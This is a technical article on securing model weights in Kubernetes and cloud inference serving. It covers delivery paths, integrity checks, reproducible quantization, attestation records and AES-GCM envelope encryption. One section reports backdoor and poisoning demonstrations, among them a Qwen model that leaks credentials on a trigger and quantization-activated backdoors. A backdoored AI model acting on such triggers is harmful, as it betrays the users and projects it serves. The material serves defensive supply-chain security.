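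*Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* compares the four delivery paths in KServe, a widely used system for serving models on Kubernetes. Its author, Georgii Kliukovkin, is an independent researcher who wrote two of the paths and has published the test program and raw data. The July 2026 study used files of 2, 14 and 140 GB, which correspond to models with 1, 7 and 70 billion parameters at two bytes each. The table gives the time in seconds from the start of the pod to its first prediction, first for a machine that has never held the model and then for one that has.

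| Delivery path | Who fetches the files | Can an admission check fix the bytes? | 2 GB | 14 GB | 140 GB |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model image running as an extra container ("modelcar") | Container software | Yes | 59.6 / 15.4 | 363.3 / 15.2 | 4,603.0 / 15.8 |
| Model image mounted as a read-only volume | Kubernetes | Yes | 38.6 / 11.5 | 443.4 / 11.4 | 4,585.5 / 11.7 |
| Model image fetched by KServe's downloader | KServe | No | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured |
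| Loose files from object storage | KServe | No | 39.6 / 30.0 | 137.8 / 128.4 | 2,318.8 / 2,441.6 |

The third path is easy to misjudge because it uses a container image, which has a digest. But KServe's own downloader fetches the image after admission, and the image appears in the pod description only as an argument to that downloader.

For a model the size of the running example, the safer paths are much faster on a machine that already has the image. Starting from the mounted volume takes 11.7 seconds, compared with 40.7 minutes from object storage. The first start on a machine takes about twice as long as with object storage, because the container software writes the image to disk and then unpacks it onto the same disk. The earlier check therefore comes with faster starts for a company that often adds servers on the same machines, but slower starts for one that always uses fresh machines.

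These are medians of ten runs, or five for the largest size, on one virtual machine with a disk limited to 125 MiB per second. The ratios are therefore more useful than the times. The files held a tiny real model padded with random data, so the figures exclude the time a large language model needs to load into GPU memory.

Even where an admission check can pin the exact bytes, it needs some setup. The description has to name the image by digest, because a label such as "v3" can later point to another image. Two common checking tools, Kyverno and Sigstore's policy-controller, needed custom configuration to find the names of images mounted as volumes. Kubernetes turned these volumes on by default only in version 1.35 and declared them stable in 1.36. One use case in *KEP-4639*, the Kubernetes proposal that introduced them, is keeping model weights separate from the program that serves them.

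### What hashing adds to the download

KServe's downloader is the natural place to check loose files in object storage, since every byte passes through it before the model server starts. Kliukovkin measured how much time a SHA-256 check would add there. Downloading 140 GB took 2,220.4 seconds without hashing and 2,219.8 seconds with hashing during the download, a difference within normal variation. Hashing in a separate pass afterwards increased the total by 53.4 percent, to 3,406.8 seconds. For 14 GB, hashing during the download added 0.05 percent and a separate pass added 7.0 percent. The 2 GB downloads took only a few seconds and varied too much to support a conclusion.

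The separate pass was slow because of the disk. The test machine had 32 GB of memory, so it could keep a recently downloaded 14 GB file in memory but had to read most of a 140 GB file back from disk. The larger file took an extra 1,186 seconds, or 118 MB per second, which is close to the disk's limit. SHA-256 can run several times faster than that.

The figure of under 0.1 percent also depends on a slow download, about 63 MB per second in this test. On a 10-gigabit connection, data can arrive at 1,250 MB per second, and hashing one stream on a slow processor core would delay the download. A downloader can avoid this by fetching and hashing several of the running example's 30 files at once. Fetching parts of a single file in parallel doesn't work as well, because SHA-256 needs the bytes in order.

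### What was in KServe by July 2026

The measurements show that the downloader could check files with little overhead, but KServe did not yet do this at the time of the study. KServe had merged support for mounted volumes, and its support for modelcars and object storage was older. Support for fetching an image through the downloader was still under review.

The proposed integrity check would let a deployment include the expected digest, a signature policy, or both. The digest identifies one exact set of files. A signature policy also works for future releases, but because old signatures stay valid, it would have to specify the expected model and version as well as the signer.

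The proposal has two modes. In "enforce" mode the pod doesn't start if the check fails or can't finish. In "warn" mode the pod starts anyway and KServe reports the problem. Warnings help an owner find unsigned models before switching to enforcement, but they don't protect anything, so Kliukovkin wants a time limit on that mode. Teams that share a cluster could have different settings, but only a cluster administrator could change them, so that a hurried team couldn't weaken its own check.

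An owner can already use Sigstore's model-validation-operator, which Red Hat includes in a commercial product. It adds an OMS signature check to any pod with a certain label. The tool checks files that are already on a volume and can't compare them with an expected digest. Since it acts only on labeled pods, the owner also needs an admission rule that rejects model servers without the label.

### The gap between checking a file and using it

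Suppose the start-up script finishes checking version 3 at 10:00 and the server opens the files at 10:02. Anyone who can write to the folder during those two minutes can replace a file that has already passed. Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem.

The gap can last much longer than two minutes. Many loaders use memory mapping, in which the operating system reads parts of a file from disk only when the program needs them, so a server may still be reading from disk long after it has "loaded" the model. Restarts also extend the gap. If the server's container crashes, Kubernetes can restart it without repeating the preparation steps, and the server then reads the files again without a new check.

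Hashing a file during the download checks the bytes before they reach the disk, so the gap between checking and loading starts slightly earlier. The check would miss any damage that occurred while the machine was writing the file. A separate pass reads the stored copy, which may be worth the extra time on a machine with unreliable disks.

The usual way to narrow the gap is to give the server a private copy that it can't change. In a pod, one container downloads and checks the files, then exits, and the server gets the same volume without write permission. The relevant part of the description looks like this:

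```yaml
initContainers:
  - name: fetch-and-verify
    volumeMounts:
      - name: model
        mountPath: /models
containers:
  - name: server
    volumeMounts:
      - name: model
        mountPath: /models
        readOnly: true
```

The `readOnly` setting restricts only the server. Another container in the pod can still write to the files if it has a writable mount, and so can an administrator of the machine. For example, a monitoring program added to the pod later, with a writable mount it doesn't need, could change the files after they are checked. An admission rule can reject any pod in which a container other than the downloader can write to the model volume.

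Linux can also check a file's data each time it reads the data from the disk. Its fs-verity feature builds a Merkle tree over a file and makes the contents permanently read-only. If someone alters the data on the disk, the next read of that part fails. The owner still has to compare the tree's root with an expected value, since an attacker could replace the file with another protected one.

Programs that save the result of a check to avoid repeating it should store that result under the digest of the files, never under their address, because the address stays the same when the files change. None of these measures protects weights that are already in memory, though a system such as Sentry can hash them again on the GPU.

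### Why the original signature doesn't cover a converted model

Every check so far compares files with ones that someone approved earlier, but converting a model deliberately changes its files. Quantization, which compresses the 140 GB model to 38.3 GB, changes nearly every byte, so the developer's signature no longer applies to the result. The same happens when someone fine-tunes all the weights or merges two models.

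A fine-tuned model can keep the developer's original signature only if the fine-tuning is saved as an adapter in its own file. The 30 original files then stay unchanged, so the signature still covers them. The person who trained the adapter signs that file separately, and the serving job checks both signatures. Merging the adapter into the weights gives a single set of files, but the developer's signature no longer covers them.

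A new signature on a quantized model shows who made the file but not what they made it from. To check that, a user has to repeat the conversion from the original weights and see whether the result matches.

### The study of 198 GGUF repositories

In their October 2026 study of 198 popular GGUF repositories, Liu and Tsai measured how often published information is enough for such a test. From each repository they chose one file and fetched only its header, 8 to 16 MB, instead of the whole model. They then looked for four things:

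- the full-precision weights that the file came from
- the version of the conversion program
- the calibration file, if the conversion used one (it records which weights matter most for typical text)
- the build environment, meaning the compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings behind the conversion program

They also searched the description pages of all 198 repositories, since a publisher might give these details in prose.

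The source weights and any calibration file were available for 148 of the 198, or for 111 if the repository itself had to hold the full-precision version. None of the 198 recorded the build environment, so the score was 0.

The GGUF format has no field for the build environment, so a file could pass that part of the test only if its description page supplied the information. The zero therefore doesn't mean that anyone tampered with the files or that nobody could reproduce them. In Liu and Tsai's own trials, guessing the environment worked for at least three of the 198 files.

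### Why the same conversion can give different files

The build environment matters because of how common GGUF formats store numbers. The conversion program divides the weights into small blocks and stores each weight as a short code, often four bits long. Roughly,

weight ≈ scale × code

where all the weights in a block share one scale. (Some formats also add an offset.) The program tries several scales and keeps the one with the smallest error. Part of that search computes expressions of the form a × b + c. Some builds round after the multiplication and again after the addition, while others do both in one step and round once. The results can differ in the last digit, and when two scales are nearly tied, that can be enough to change the winner and the codes that go with it.

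Liu and Tsai confirmed this by converting one model on an Apple computer and on an ordinary x86 machine. With default settings, the output differed between the machines for three of four formats. All four matched once they set the option `-ffp-contract=off` on both compilers, which prevents the two operations from being combined. The option had no measurable effect on quality. The model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 10.750 with the option and 10.744 without.

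They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. The description pages gave enough detail to reproduce only one. They omitted the arithmetic setting and the recipe, which is the number format for each tensor. A name such as "Q4_K_M" suggests a single format, but publishers often store some tensors more precisely. With both details supplied, seven files matched exactly on x86, as mentioned earlier, but only five did on the Apple computer. The one file that never matched came from an older release of the conversion program. The program adapts to the processor it is built on, and none of the six configurations they tried reproduced the file.

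The recipe mattered for other files too. For one small model, Liu and Tsai reproduced none of the 23 published versions from the format name alone, but all 23 once they had the recipe. For an IBM Granite model, the recipe raised the number of matching tensors from 263 to all 363. The recipe is easy to find because the published file's header lists every tensor's format.

The calibration file was harder to reproduce. Liu and Tsai recomputed one from the same text and model, and all 186 sets of values differed slightly from the published ones. Using the new file changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to share the calibration file itself, not just name the text used to make it.

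These trials covered only one conversion program, llama.cpp, and a few models, all converted by one publisher that discloses more than most. A change that would make the arithmetic setting llama.cpp's default was still awaiting approval in September 2026.

### Why close isn't good enough

If honest conversions can differ, a user might accept any file that is close to the expected one. Liu and Tsai tested this by comparing honest differences with deliberate edits. Random tampering was usually detectable, because changing a code by one step moves a weight about 20 times as far as a typical rounding difference. But a user who doesn't know the build environment has to allow for several possible ones. In a model with 1.5 billion parameters, about two million small edits could fit within that tolerance.

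An attacker who chooses the edits carefully needs far fewer. Liu and Tsai got a model to complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by making small changes, all below their threshold, to the numbers for a single word. The same method failed on another prompt, but the successful case shows that closeness doesn't prove nobody tampered with the weights during conversion.

Checking a random sample of blocks has a similar weakness. If an attacker has altered m of N blocks and the user repeats the conversion for k of them, the chance of finding at least one altered block is

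P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is at least 1 − e^(−km/N). The running example has about 273 million blocks of 256 weights. If the attacker altered 100 of them, a 95 percent chance of detection takes about 8.2 million blocks, or 3 percent of the model. If the attacker altered only one, it takes 95 percent of the model. A careful attacker changes little, so the user may as well repeat the whole conversion and compare digests.

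### What a conversion record should contain

Sharif (2026) proposes a format for the signed record that Liu and Tsai recommend. The proposal, *Cryptographic Attestation for AI Model Lifecycle*, is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many internet standards. It describes a chain of signed records from the training data through the weights and any quantization to each answer the model gives. The table compares the draft's quantization record, as of March 2026, with what Liu and Tsai found necessary.

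| Item | Why a checker needs it | In the March 2026 draft? |
|---|---|---|
| Digest and signature of the source weights | Ties the result to one particular model | Yes |
| Number format of every tensor | The overall name often isn't enough | Only the overall name |
| The calibration file and its digest | Recomputing it gives different values | No |
| Release and digest of the conversion program | Releases differ in how they convert | Yes |
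| Compiler, processor type and arithmetic settings | They can change the stored codes | No |
| Digests of the tokenizer, chat template and other settings | They affect answers without changing any weight | Only as part of the finished file |
| Digest of the finished file | The value to compare | Yes |

The draft also records the error that quantization introduced in each layer, so that users can reject a file with unusually large errors. This would catch crude tampering, but the "hot" example shows how an attacker could stay within the limits. Sharif's revised version, dated August 26, still doesn't require the calibration file or enough detail to recreate the build, according to Liu and Tsai. Both versions are one person's submission, and the IETF has not adopted either as a standard.

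A record is more useful if a later step depends on it. Liu and Tsai cite a proposal by Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos for release gates, which would let a model move to the next stage only if the claims about its training and release can be verified. An owner can build a simple version of this today. One machine compresses the example model, a second machine under different administrators repeats the work, and the release signer signs the result only if the digests match. An intruder would then have to take over both machines to change the result undetected.

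Because llama.cpp writes the calibration file's path into its output, two copies can differ in a whole-file comparison even if nobody has tampered with either. Using the same path on both machines avoids this mismatch.

Full fine-tuning is harder to verify by repeating it, because it costs far more and many training jobs don't give identical results when rerun. A record of the original weights, data, code and settings is still worth signing, but for now users mostly have to trust that it is accurate.

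### A valid signature on a harmful model

Even a perfect record only shows where a file came from. If the model had a backdoor before its developer signed it, every digest will still match and the signature will still be valid.

Adding a backdoor takes little money or equipment. The security company ProjectDiscovery hid one in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a downloadable Alibaba model, using a public dataset and a rented GPU. Help Net Security reports that the altered model, working as a coding assistant, leaked a project's credentials when given a specific trigger. The researchers think almost none of the tools companies now run would detect the backdoor. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* describes another experiment, in which Katie Paxton-Fear of Manchester Metropolitan University made a model write code with a serious security flaw, using ten poisoned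 training examples, about an hour and less than $100.

Both demonstrations altered a model after its original developer had finished with it. If the developer had signed the original, a user who required that signature would have rejected the altered copy. The signature would not have protected a user who chose to trust the person who altered the model, perhaps because that person offered a convenient fine-tuned version.

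An attacker can also prepare a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once someone quantizes it. Repeating the quantization doesn't expose the attack, because the person who quantized the model did so honestly and the repeat produces exactly the same harmful file. Sharif cites a success rate of 88.7 percent for an attack of this kind. Liu and Tsai tried the published code of one such attack on a small model and didn't get a working backdoor, so success may depend heavily on the model and the setup.

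In October 2026, Microsoft and NVIDIA advised companies that run downloaded models to "establish provenance before behavior". They recommended using a signature to confirm that the files are the ones the developer published, and recording an open risk if there is no signature. Checking provenance first makes sense because test results apply only to the files tested. If a company tests one copy and then downloads another without comparing digests, the results may not apply to the model it runs.

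For the same reason, the company should test the version it will deploy. According to the same guidance, fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its safety training without hurting its performance on ordinary tasks. If the company plans to run the 38.3 GB version, it should save that version's test results with its digest and promote only files with that digest.

Tests can still miss a backdoor, because a model may behave normally until it receives a trigger that no tester thought to try. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes several properties that backdoors tend to share, as groundwork for a practical scanner. On December 1, NVIDIA released Model Risk Bench, a free set of tools for finding and reducing risks in models, which it developed with Microsoft and other companies (Infosecurity Magazine, *NVIDIA and Microsoft Develop New AI Risk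 Controls for Open Models*, 2026). Until such tools can reliably rule out a backdoor, a company can limit the damage by restricting what the model can reach. The altered Qwen model, for example, could hand over credentials only because it had access to them.

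## Encrypting stored weights and choosing who holds the key

Unlike digests and signatures, encryption stops a thief who copies the file from reading it, as long as the thief lacks the key. The key is only 32 bytes, so the owner can guard it far more closely than 140 GB of weights. Most of the decisions about encryption are about who may use the key.

### Two keys for one model

Envelope encryption uses two kinds of key. A data encryption key (DEK) encrypts the files, and a key encryption key (KEK) encrypts, or "wraps", the DEK. The KEK stays in a key management service (KMS), which performs operations with it and logs each one. With AWS's KMS, the job that releases version 3 works as follows:

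1. The job asks the KMS for a new DEK. As AWS's *GenerateDataKey* describes, the reply contains two copies of a random key, one in plaintext and one wrapped by the KEK.
2. The job encrypts the files with the plaintext DEK, using AES-256-GCM, a standard cipher that also detects changes.
3. The job stores the wrapped DEK with the encrypted files.
4. The job erases the plaintext DEK from memory.

A serving machine reverses the process:

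1. The machine downloads the encrypted files and the wrapped DEK.
2. It sends the wrapped DEK to the KMS.
3. The KMS checks that the machine's account may decrypt with this KEK, logs the request and returns the plaintext DEK.
4. The machine decrypts the files and erases the DEK.

The wrapped DEK can be stored without keeping it secret, because no one can unwrap it without the KEK. But it should be backed up, because losing it would make the model unreadable, just as losing the KEK would.

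A KMS is built for small inputs, so it doesn't encrypt the weights itself. It works inside hardware security modules, tamper-resistant devices that keep keys from leaving. AWS's *Encrypt* gives a limit of 4 KB per call, which keeps the service fast. Encrypting 140 GB that way would take about 34 million calls and send every byte to the KMS and back. With envelope encryption, the KMS handles one short key however large the model is, and it never receives the weights.

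One data encryption key (DEK) per model version is usually enough. If all ten serving machines restart, they make ten unwrap requests, rather than the 300 they would make if each of the 30 files had its own DEK. Separate DEKs would help only if some readers needed just some of the files, but a model is of little use without all of them.

The role table lets a serving job decrypt only one version, even though several versions may share a KEK. AWS supports this with an encryption context, a set of labels that the job supplies when it requests the DEK. The KMS unwraps the DEK only if these labels match the ones used to wrap it. The owner can also write a key policy that lets the version 3 account decrypt only when the label is "version 3". The labels appear unencrypted in the KMS log, so they shouldn't include the code name of a secret model.

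### How AES-GCM works

GCM processes data in blocks of 16 bytes. For each block P, the program encrypts a nonce (a 12-byte number that it uses only once with that key) together with a block counter, and combines the result with the data:

C = P ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ counter)

The reader repeats the operation to recover P. This encryption hides the weights but doesn't prevent editing, because flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of P. An attacker who knows the model's structure can work out where each number sits in the file, and could reverse the signs of chosen weights without the key.

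GCM therefore adds a 16-byte tag:

T = GHASH(H, A, C) ⊕ AES(K, nonce ‖ 1), where H = AES(K, 0)

GHASH treats the blocks of A and C as the coefficients of a polynomial and evaluates it at the secret point H. A is additional data, such as a file's name, that GCM protects with the tag but doesn't encrypt. The reader recomputes the tag and rejects the data if the two tags differ.

The block counter has only 32 bits, which limits how much data one operation can encrypt. NIST sets the maximum at 2^39 − 256 bits, or 68,719,476,704 bytes, which is 32 bytes short of 64 GiB. Encrypting the running example takes at least three operations, and encrypting its 912 GB checkpoint takes 14.

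Each of the 30 weight files, about 4.7 GB, could be encrypted in one operation, but much smaller chunks work better. A program shouldn't use decrypted data until it has checked the tag, so with one tag per file it would have to hold 4.7 GB in memory or write unchecked weights to disk. With 4 MiB chunks, it can decrypt, check and pass on the data one chunk at a time, or process several chunks at once. Short chunks also make forgery harder. NIST warns that an attacker's chance of producing a valid tag grows with message length, and considers GCM poorly suited to very long messages.

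Encrypted as one stream, the 140 GB model splits into 33,379 chunks of 4 MiB. Each chunk adds a 12-byte nonce and a 16-byte tag, or about 0.93 MB for the whole model. Encrypting the 30 files separately adds at most 29 more chunks, because each file can end with a partial one.

NIST's *Second Pre-Draft Call for Comments* (2026) proposes a wider variant of GCM, called wGCM, with a 64-bit block counter that would remove the length limit for any model that exists today. NIST also plans to drop tags shorter than 96 bits from ordinary GCM. Model files should have the full 128-bit tag anyway, since a shorter one saves almost no space.

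### Keeping the chunks in order

Each tag covers only its own chunk. An attacker with write access could swap two chunks, repeat one or cut off the end of a file, and every remaining tag would still be valid. The fix is to include each chunk's position in the additional data, as in this script:

```python
import os, struct
import boto3
from cryptography.hazmat.primitives.ciphers.aead import AESGCM

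CHUNK = 4 * 1024 * 1024
reply = boto3.client("kms").generate_data_key(
    KeyId=os.environ["KEK_ARN"], KeySpec="AES_256",
    EncryptionContext={"model": "model-70b", "version": "3"})
aes = AESGCM(reply["Plaintext"])

with open("model-70b-v3.key", "xb") as f:
    f.write(reply["CiphertextBlob"])          # the wrapped DEK

def encrypt(path, number):
    total = -(-os.path.getsize(path) // CHUNK)     # rounds up
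    with open(path, "rb") as src, open(path + ".enc", "xb") as out:
        for i in range(total):
            nonce = struct.pack(">IQ", number, i)
            label = f"model-70b/v3/{number}/{i}/{total}".encode()
            out.write(nonce + aes.encrypt(nonce, src.read(CHUNK), label))
```

Each chunk's label contains the model, version, file number, chunk number and total number of chunks. The program reading the file must build the label itself from the file it is meant to load and the chunk it has reached. If an attacker swaps two chunks, their labels no longer match and their tags fail verification. If an attacker removes the last chunk, the program calculates a smaller total from the file's size, so every tag in that file fails. An empty file has no tags to check, so the program must reject it explicitly.

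`KEK_ARN` holds the full identifier of the KEK. AWS also accepts a short alias but warns that S3 looks it up in the requester's account. A file can then be encrypted under a key that belongs to the uploader rather than the storage owner. Using the full identifier everywhere avoids this.

### What happens when a nonce repeats

Repeating a nonce with the same DEK breaks both the secrecy and the tamper protection. The two chunks are combined with the same AES output, which cancels out when an attacker combines the encrypted chunks:

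C ⊕ C′ = P ⊕ P′

An attacker who knows one of the chunks can then compute the other. This is a realistic risk for models because many private ones are fine-tuned from public ones and share files or layers with them. Two checkpoints saved an hour apart contain nearly the same numbers, so even an attacker who knows neither chunk can combine the encrypted versions to see which weights changed.

An attacker can also combine the two tags into an equation in which H is the only unknown, and solving it lets them make valid tags for altered chunks. NIST says that avoiding repeated nonces is almost as important as keeping the key secret.

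Numbers can easily repeat after a restart. Suppose a training job encrypts all its checkpoints under one DEK and numbers the chunks from zero. If the job crashes and restarts with the same DEK, it will reuse the early numbers for different weights. The simplest remedy is to use a new DEK for every checkpoint, because numbers only have to be unique under each key. The script above requests a new DEK each time it runs, but the user must still give every file a different number.

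NIST allows a program to build nonces from a counter or generate them randomly. For counters, it suggests four bytes to identify the device or context and eight to count operations. The script uses these fields for the file number and the chunk number. With random 12-byte nonces, NIST allows at most 2^32 operations per key. The running example has 33,379 chunks, far below that limit, and the chance of any repeat with random nonces would be about 1 in 10^20.

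The same limit matters for the KEK, because a heavily used KEK may wrap billions of DEKs. AWS avoids the limit by deriving a separate key from the KEK for each operation, using a random 128-bit value.

When several machines write under one DEK and can't coordinate their counters, AES-GCM-SIV is safer than AES-GCM. If a nonce repeats, an attacker learns only whether the two messages are identical. According to the Internet Research Task Force's specification, AES-GCM-SIV decrypts at within 5 percent of AES-GCM's speed and encrypts at about two-thirds of it. Encryption is slower because it takes two passes over the data.

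### Who holds the key

In the steps above, the owner encrypts the files before uploading them. Cloud storage services can also encrypt the files themselves, with keys that the provider or the customer controls. The table compares five arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who can decrypt | Who can stop decryption | What the logs show | What can break |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider-managed key | The provider, for anyone its storage rules admit | The provider; the owner can only change the storage rules or delete the files | File reads, if the owner turns that log on | Nothing extra |
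| Customer-managed key in the provider's KMS | The provider, for anyone the rules admit, while the key works | The owner, by disabling the key or removing permission to use it | Uses of the key | A disabled or deleted key makes the files unreadable |
| Key supplied with each request | Anyone with the key and storage access; the provider during the request | Whoever holds the key, by not sending it | File requests, but no separate record of the key | Every reader needs a copy of the key, and losing it loses the files |
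| External key manager | The provider, each time the manager unwraps a key | The owner or the company that runs the manager | Requests at both the provider and the manager | An outage at the manager stops new reads |
| Encryption before upload | Only programs that can unwrap the DEK | Whoever controls the KEK | Each unwrapping of the DEK | Cloud services can't read the files without the owner's decryption program |

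Provider-managed keys need no setup. Google Cloud encrypts all stored data this way by default, but customers can't view the keys or their usage logs, and several customers' data may share one KEK.

Supplying the key with each request used to appeal to customers who didn't want the provider to keep a lasting copy. Google's version holds the key only in memory, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Key Management Service overview*. AWS announced on April 6, in *Amazon S3 starts rolling out new security best practice* (2026), that S3 now disables this method for new buckets and for existing buckets in accounts that had no files encrypted this way. Uploads to those buckets that try to use it fail with a 403 error unless the owner turns it back on.

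There is little reason to turn on encryption with customer-supplied keys for model weights. If ten machines served the model, each would need the key itself, so a break-in at any of them would expose it. An attacker with a stolen storage credential can also use the feature for extortion by re-encrypting the owner's files under a key that only the attacker has, without access to the owner's KMS.

An external key manager keeps the KEK outside the provider's systems, but the provider still decrypts the files whenever the manager unwraps a key. The owner can refuse future requests, but another system has to stay online. Google Cloud's *Customer-managed encryption keys (CMEK)* warns that its AI platform rejects requests while an external key is unavailable, and that access can take up to 10 minutes to return afterwards.

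Of the five arrangements, only encryption before upload keeps readable weights from the storage service, but the provider may still be able to read them elsewhere. If the owner keeps the KEK in the same provider's KMS and serves the model on the provider's machines, the provider runs the storage, the key service and the computers that hold the decrypted weights in memory. Moving the KEK to another company or to the owner's own hardware security module removes the provider's control of the key. The weights in memory remain exposed unless the hardware protects them, so some owners release keys only after checking proof of what software a machine is running.

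Encrypting the weights before upload and keeping the KEK in a separate cloud account is a sensible choice for the running example. A recent processor core can usually run AES-GCM at a gigabyte per second or more, so decrypting 140 GB adds a few minutes at most, and much less on several cores. The main drawback is having to maintain the decryption program. A company that relies on a managed AI platform may not have this option, because the platform has to read the files itself.

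### What a customer's key covers on AI platforms

Managed AI platforms make extra copies of a model as they train and serve it, and a customer-managed key doesn't always cover every copy. The table compares Amazon SageMaker, Google's Agent Platform (formerly Vertex AI), two Microsoft services and Fireworks, a company that fine-tunes and hosts models.

| Service | Covered by the customer's key | Not covered | Settings to make at the start |
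|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon SageMaker | Model output in S3; data disks for training and serving | Operating system disks; drives built into some machines; output in S3 directory buckets | On HyperPod clusters, the key for each group of machines |
| Google Agent Platform | Uploaded models, evaluation results, model files for serving, disks of training machines | Weights in memory; job names and other metadata; tuning on TPUs, Google's AI chips | The key for each resource; for training, the key must be in the same region |
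| Azure Machine Learning | Job records and descriptions of models and data | Operating system and temporary disks | Extra protection for sensitive data; the key vault |
| Azure OpenAI and Microsoft Foundry | Training files, fine-tuned models, project files, evaluation data | Operating system disks used in fine-tuning | The key store; a project can't return to Microsoft-managed keys |
| Fireworks | Training and evaluation datasets; intermediate checkpoints | Final weights; requests and answers | Fireworks staff must register the key |

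The gap at Fireworks is the most surprising, because the final weights are what most owners want to protect. Fireworks lists encrypting final weights under the customer's key, and deploying models encrypted this way, as "coming soon". Its customer-key service supports only LoRA fine-tuning, which produces a small adapter, and not training that changes all the weights. The base model is often public, so the adapter may be the only secret part, but the customer's key stops protecting it when training ends.

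Fireworks follows the envelope steps closely for the data it covers. The KEK stays in the customer's own account at AWS, Google or Azure, and Fireworks asks for permission only to encrypt and decrypt with it. Each dataset or checkpoint gets its own DEK. The upload programs encrypt data before it leaves the customer's computer. The upload web page doesn't do this yet, and customers with this protection can't use that page. During training, Fireworks' machines hold the data in memory unencrypted.

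On SageMaker, whether the customer's key applies can depend on the type of machine. AWS's *Notebook instances, SageMaker AI jobs, and Endpoints* explains that machines with built-in drives encrypt those drives in hardware, and the customer can't use a KMS key instead. Large GPU machines often have such drives, so the 30 files may be on one while the model is being served. If the customer names no key for an ordinary data disk, SageMaker encrypts the disk with a temporary key and discards the key right afterward. For a disk that lasts only for one job, this is arguably as safe as a customer's key.

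AWS's documentation is inconsistent about which key encrypts the finished model by default. The same page says SageMaker uses the account's default KMS key, while AWS's *Protect Data at Rest Using Encryption* says it uses a key managed by S3. An owner who cares which key is used should name one in every job request. Sharing the model with another AWS account also requires naming a key, because the default key can't be shared.

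HyperPod, SageMaker's service for large training clusters, has stricter limits. AWS (2026) says a customer can't change the key for a group of machines, and has to create a new group with the new key and delete the old group. HyperPod also doesn't send an encryption context, so a key policy that requires the "version 3" label would prevent the cluster from accessing its own disks.

Encryption settings for one cloud service often don't apply to other services used with it. Google Cloud says a customer key on Agent Platform doesn't cover other products used alongside it. For example, when a batch job writes predictions to the customer's own storage, that storage's settings determine how they are encrypted. Microsoft says Azure Machine Learning customers are responsible for setting the encryption of the storage account attached to their workspace, so choosing a key for the workspace isn't enough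 to protect weights kept in that account.

Azure Machine Learning's option for sensitive data, `hbi_workspace`, encrypts the temporary disks of computing clusters and clears them between jobs. The encryption uses only keys that Microsoft manages. The customer can set the option only when creating the workspace, so a customer who wants it later may have to move everything to a new workspace. If the subscription already had clusters, the customer must also ask Microsoft support to turn on the disk encryption.

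### Do customer-managed keys improve security?

Microsoft tells customers they can get "extra security" by adding a layer of encryption with their own keys. A personal blog post, *Disk encryption in AWS is close to useless and potentially harmful*, treats cloud disk encryption as security theater. It asks how likely someone is to break into a data center, find the disks that hold one customer's data and reconstruct the contents.

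Disk theft is a weak reason to pay for a customer-managed key, since default encryption already makes a stolen disk unreadable. Any benefit has to come from control over the key, and the usual arguments are that this control adds a second permission, a log and a way to cut off access.

The permissions needed to download an encrypted file depend on the provider. On AWS, a user downloading a file encrypted under a KMS key needs permission both to read the file and to decrypt with the key. If an engineer accidentally gives everyone in the company read access to the weights folder, employees without permission to use the key still can't download readable weights. AWS recommends KMS encryption partly for this reason.

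On Google Cloud, the same mistake would expose the weights, because a Google service account decrypts the files and the person requesting them needs no permission on the key. The owner can revoke the service account's access to the key, but then nobody can read the weights.

Even on AWS, the second permission, to decrypt the weights, is only as strict as the key's policy. S3 can use a default KMS key that AWS manages. According to an answer on the AWS re:Post forum, that key's policy lets any user in the account use it through S3, and customers can't edit the policy. The starting policy on a customer-managed key also relies on the account's ordinary permission rules, so an administrator with permission for every action can decrypt the weights too. For the key to add a second barrier, the owner must limit its policy to the roles that need it, preferably with a different administrator in charge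 of the key.

AWS makes the key request in the name of the user who asked for the file, so the key log shows who decrypted it. By default, AWS records key use but not reads of individual files. On Google Cloud, the service account makes the request, so the owner has to compare the key log with the storage log to find the user.

Disabling the key stops future decryption, but its effect on models already running depends on the service. Google's Agent Platform removes a deployed model automatically when the customer disables its key. Fireworks keeps an unwrapped data encryption key for about five minutes, after which running jobs fail. On Azure OpenAI, Microsoft's *Azure OpenAI Service encryption of data at rest* says that revoking the key blocks new deployments, but fine-tuned models already deployed keep answering requests until someone deletes the deployments. Revoking the key does not protect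 weights that a thief has already copied in unencrypted form.

A customer-managed key doesn't stop an attacker who takes over an account authorized to read the stored weights and use the key, because the provider will decrypt the weights for that account. The provider still decrypts the files, so a customer-managed key in its key management service also offers little protection if the provider's own systems are compromised.

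Customer-managed keys are worth using on AWS when different people control the keys and the storage, because they guard against a common kind of permission mistake. On Google Cloud, they mainly provide a way to cut off access in an emergency and a record of key use. Encrypting before upload gives the owner a second permission to control on either cloud, because the reader has to request the data encryption key directly from the key management service.

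### Why encrypted weights still need a signature

GCM's tag is not a substitute for a signature, although both reveal changes. The tag has the same weakness as HMAC, because an intruder who takes the DEK from one serving machine's memory can alter a chunk and compute a valid new tag.

An attacker may not need the original DEK. Anyone who can write to the registry and request new DEKs under the KEK can encrypt a different model and store it with its own wrapped key, and every tag will be correct. Serving accounts should therefore be allowed only to decrypt, and only release and training jobs should be able to request new DEKs.

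The tag also doesn't tie the encrypted data to a single key. Someone who knows two keys can construct a file that decrypts to different contents under each and passes the tag check both times. Cryptographers say that GCM lacks key commitment. AWS's *Key Commitment Issues in S3 Encryption Clients* (2025) reported the problem in AWS's libraries for encrypting files before upload, in six programming languages. For the Java version, *CVE-2025-14763* (2025), from INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, explains that an attacker with write access could substitute a wrapped key that made the same file decrypt to something else. This worked only if the library kept the wrapped key in a separate file instead of in the encrypted file's metadata, and version 4.0.0 fixed it.

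A signature on the original files catches all three attacks, because the decrypted weights no longer match the signed manifest. The release signer should therefore sign the files before encrypting them. A serving machine decrypts the files, rejecting any chunk with a bad tag, then verifies the signature on the decrypted files before loading the model.

If the owner signed only the encrypted files, an attacker who exploited the key commitment problem could change what the files decrypt to without invalidating the signature. The owner would also have to sign the files again after encrypting the model under a new DEK, since that changes every byte. A signature on the unencrypted weights stays valid when the owner changes the DEK, moves to another cloud or sends the model to a customer who encrypts it differently.

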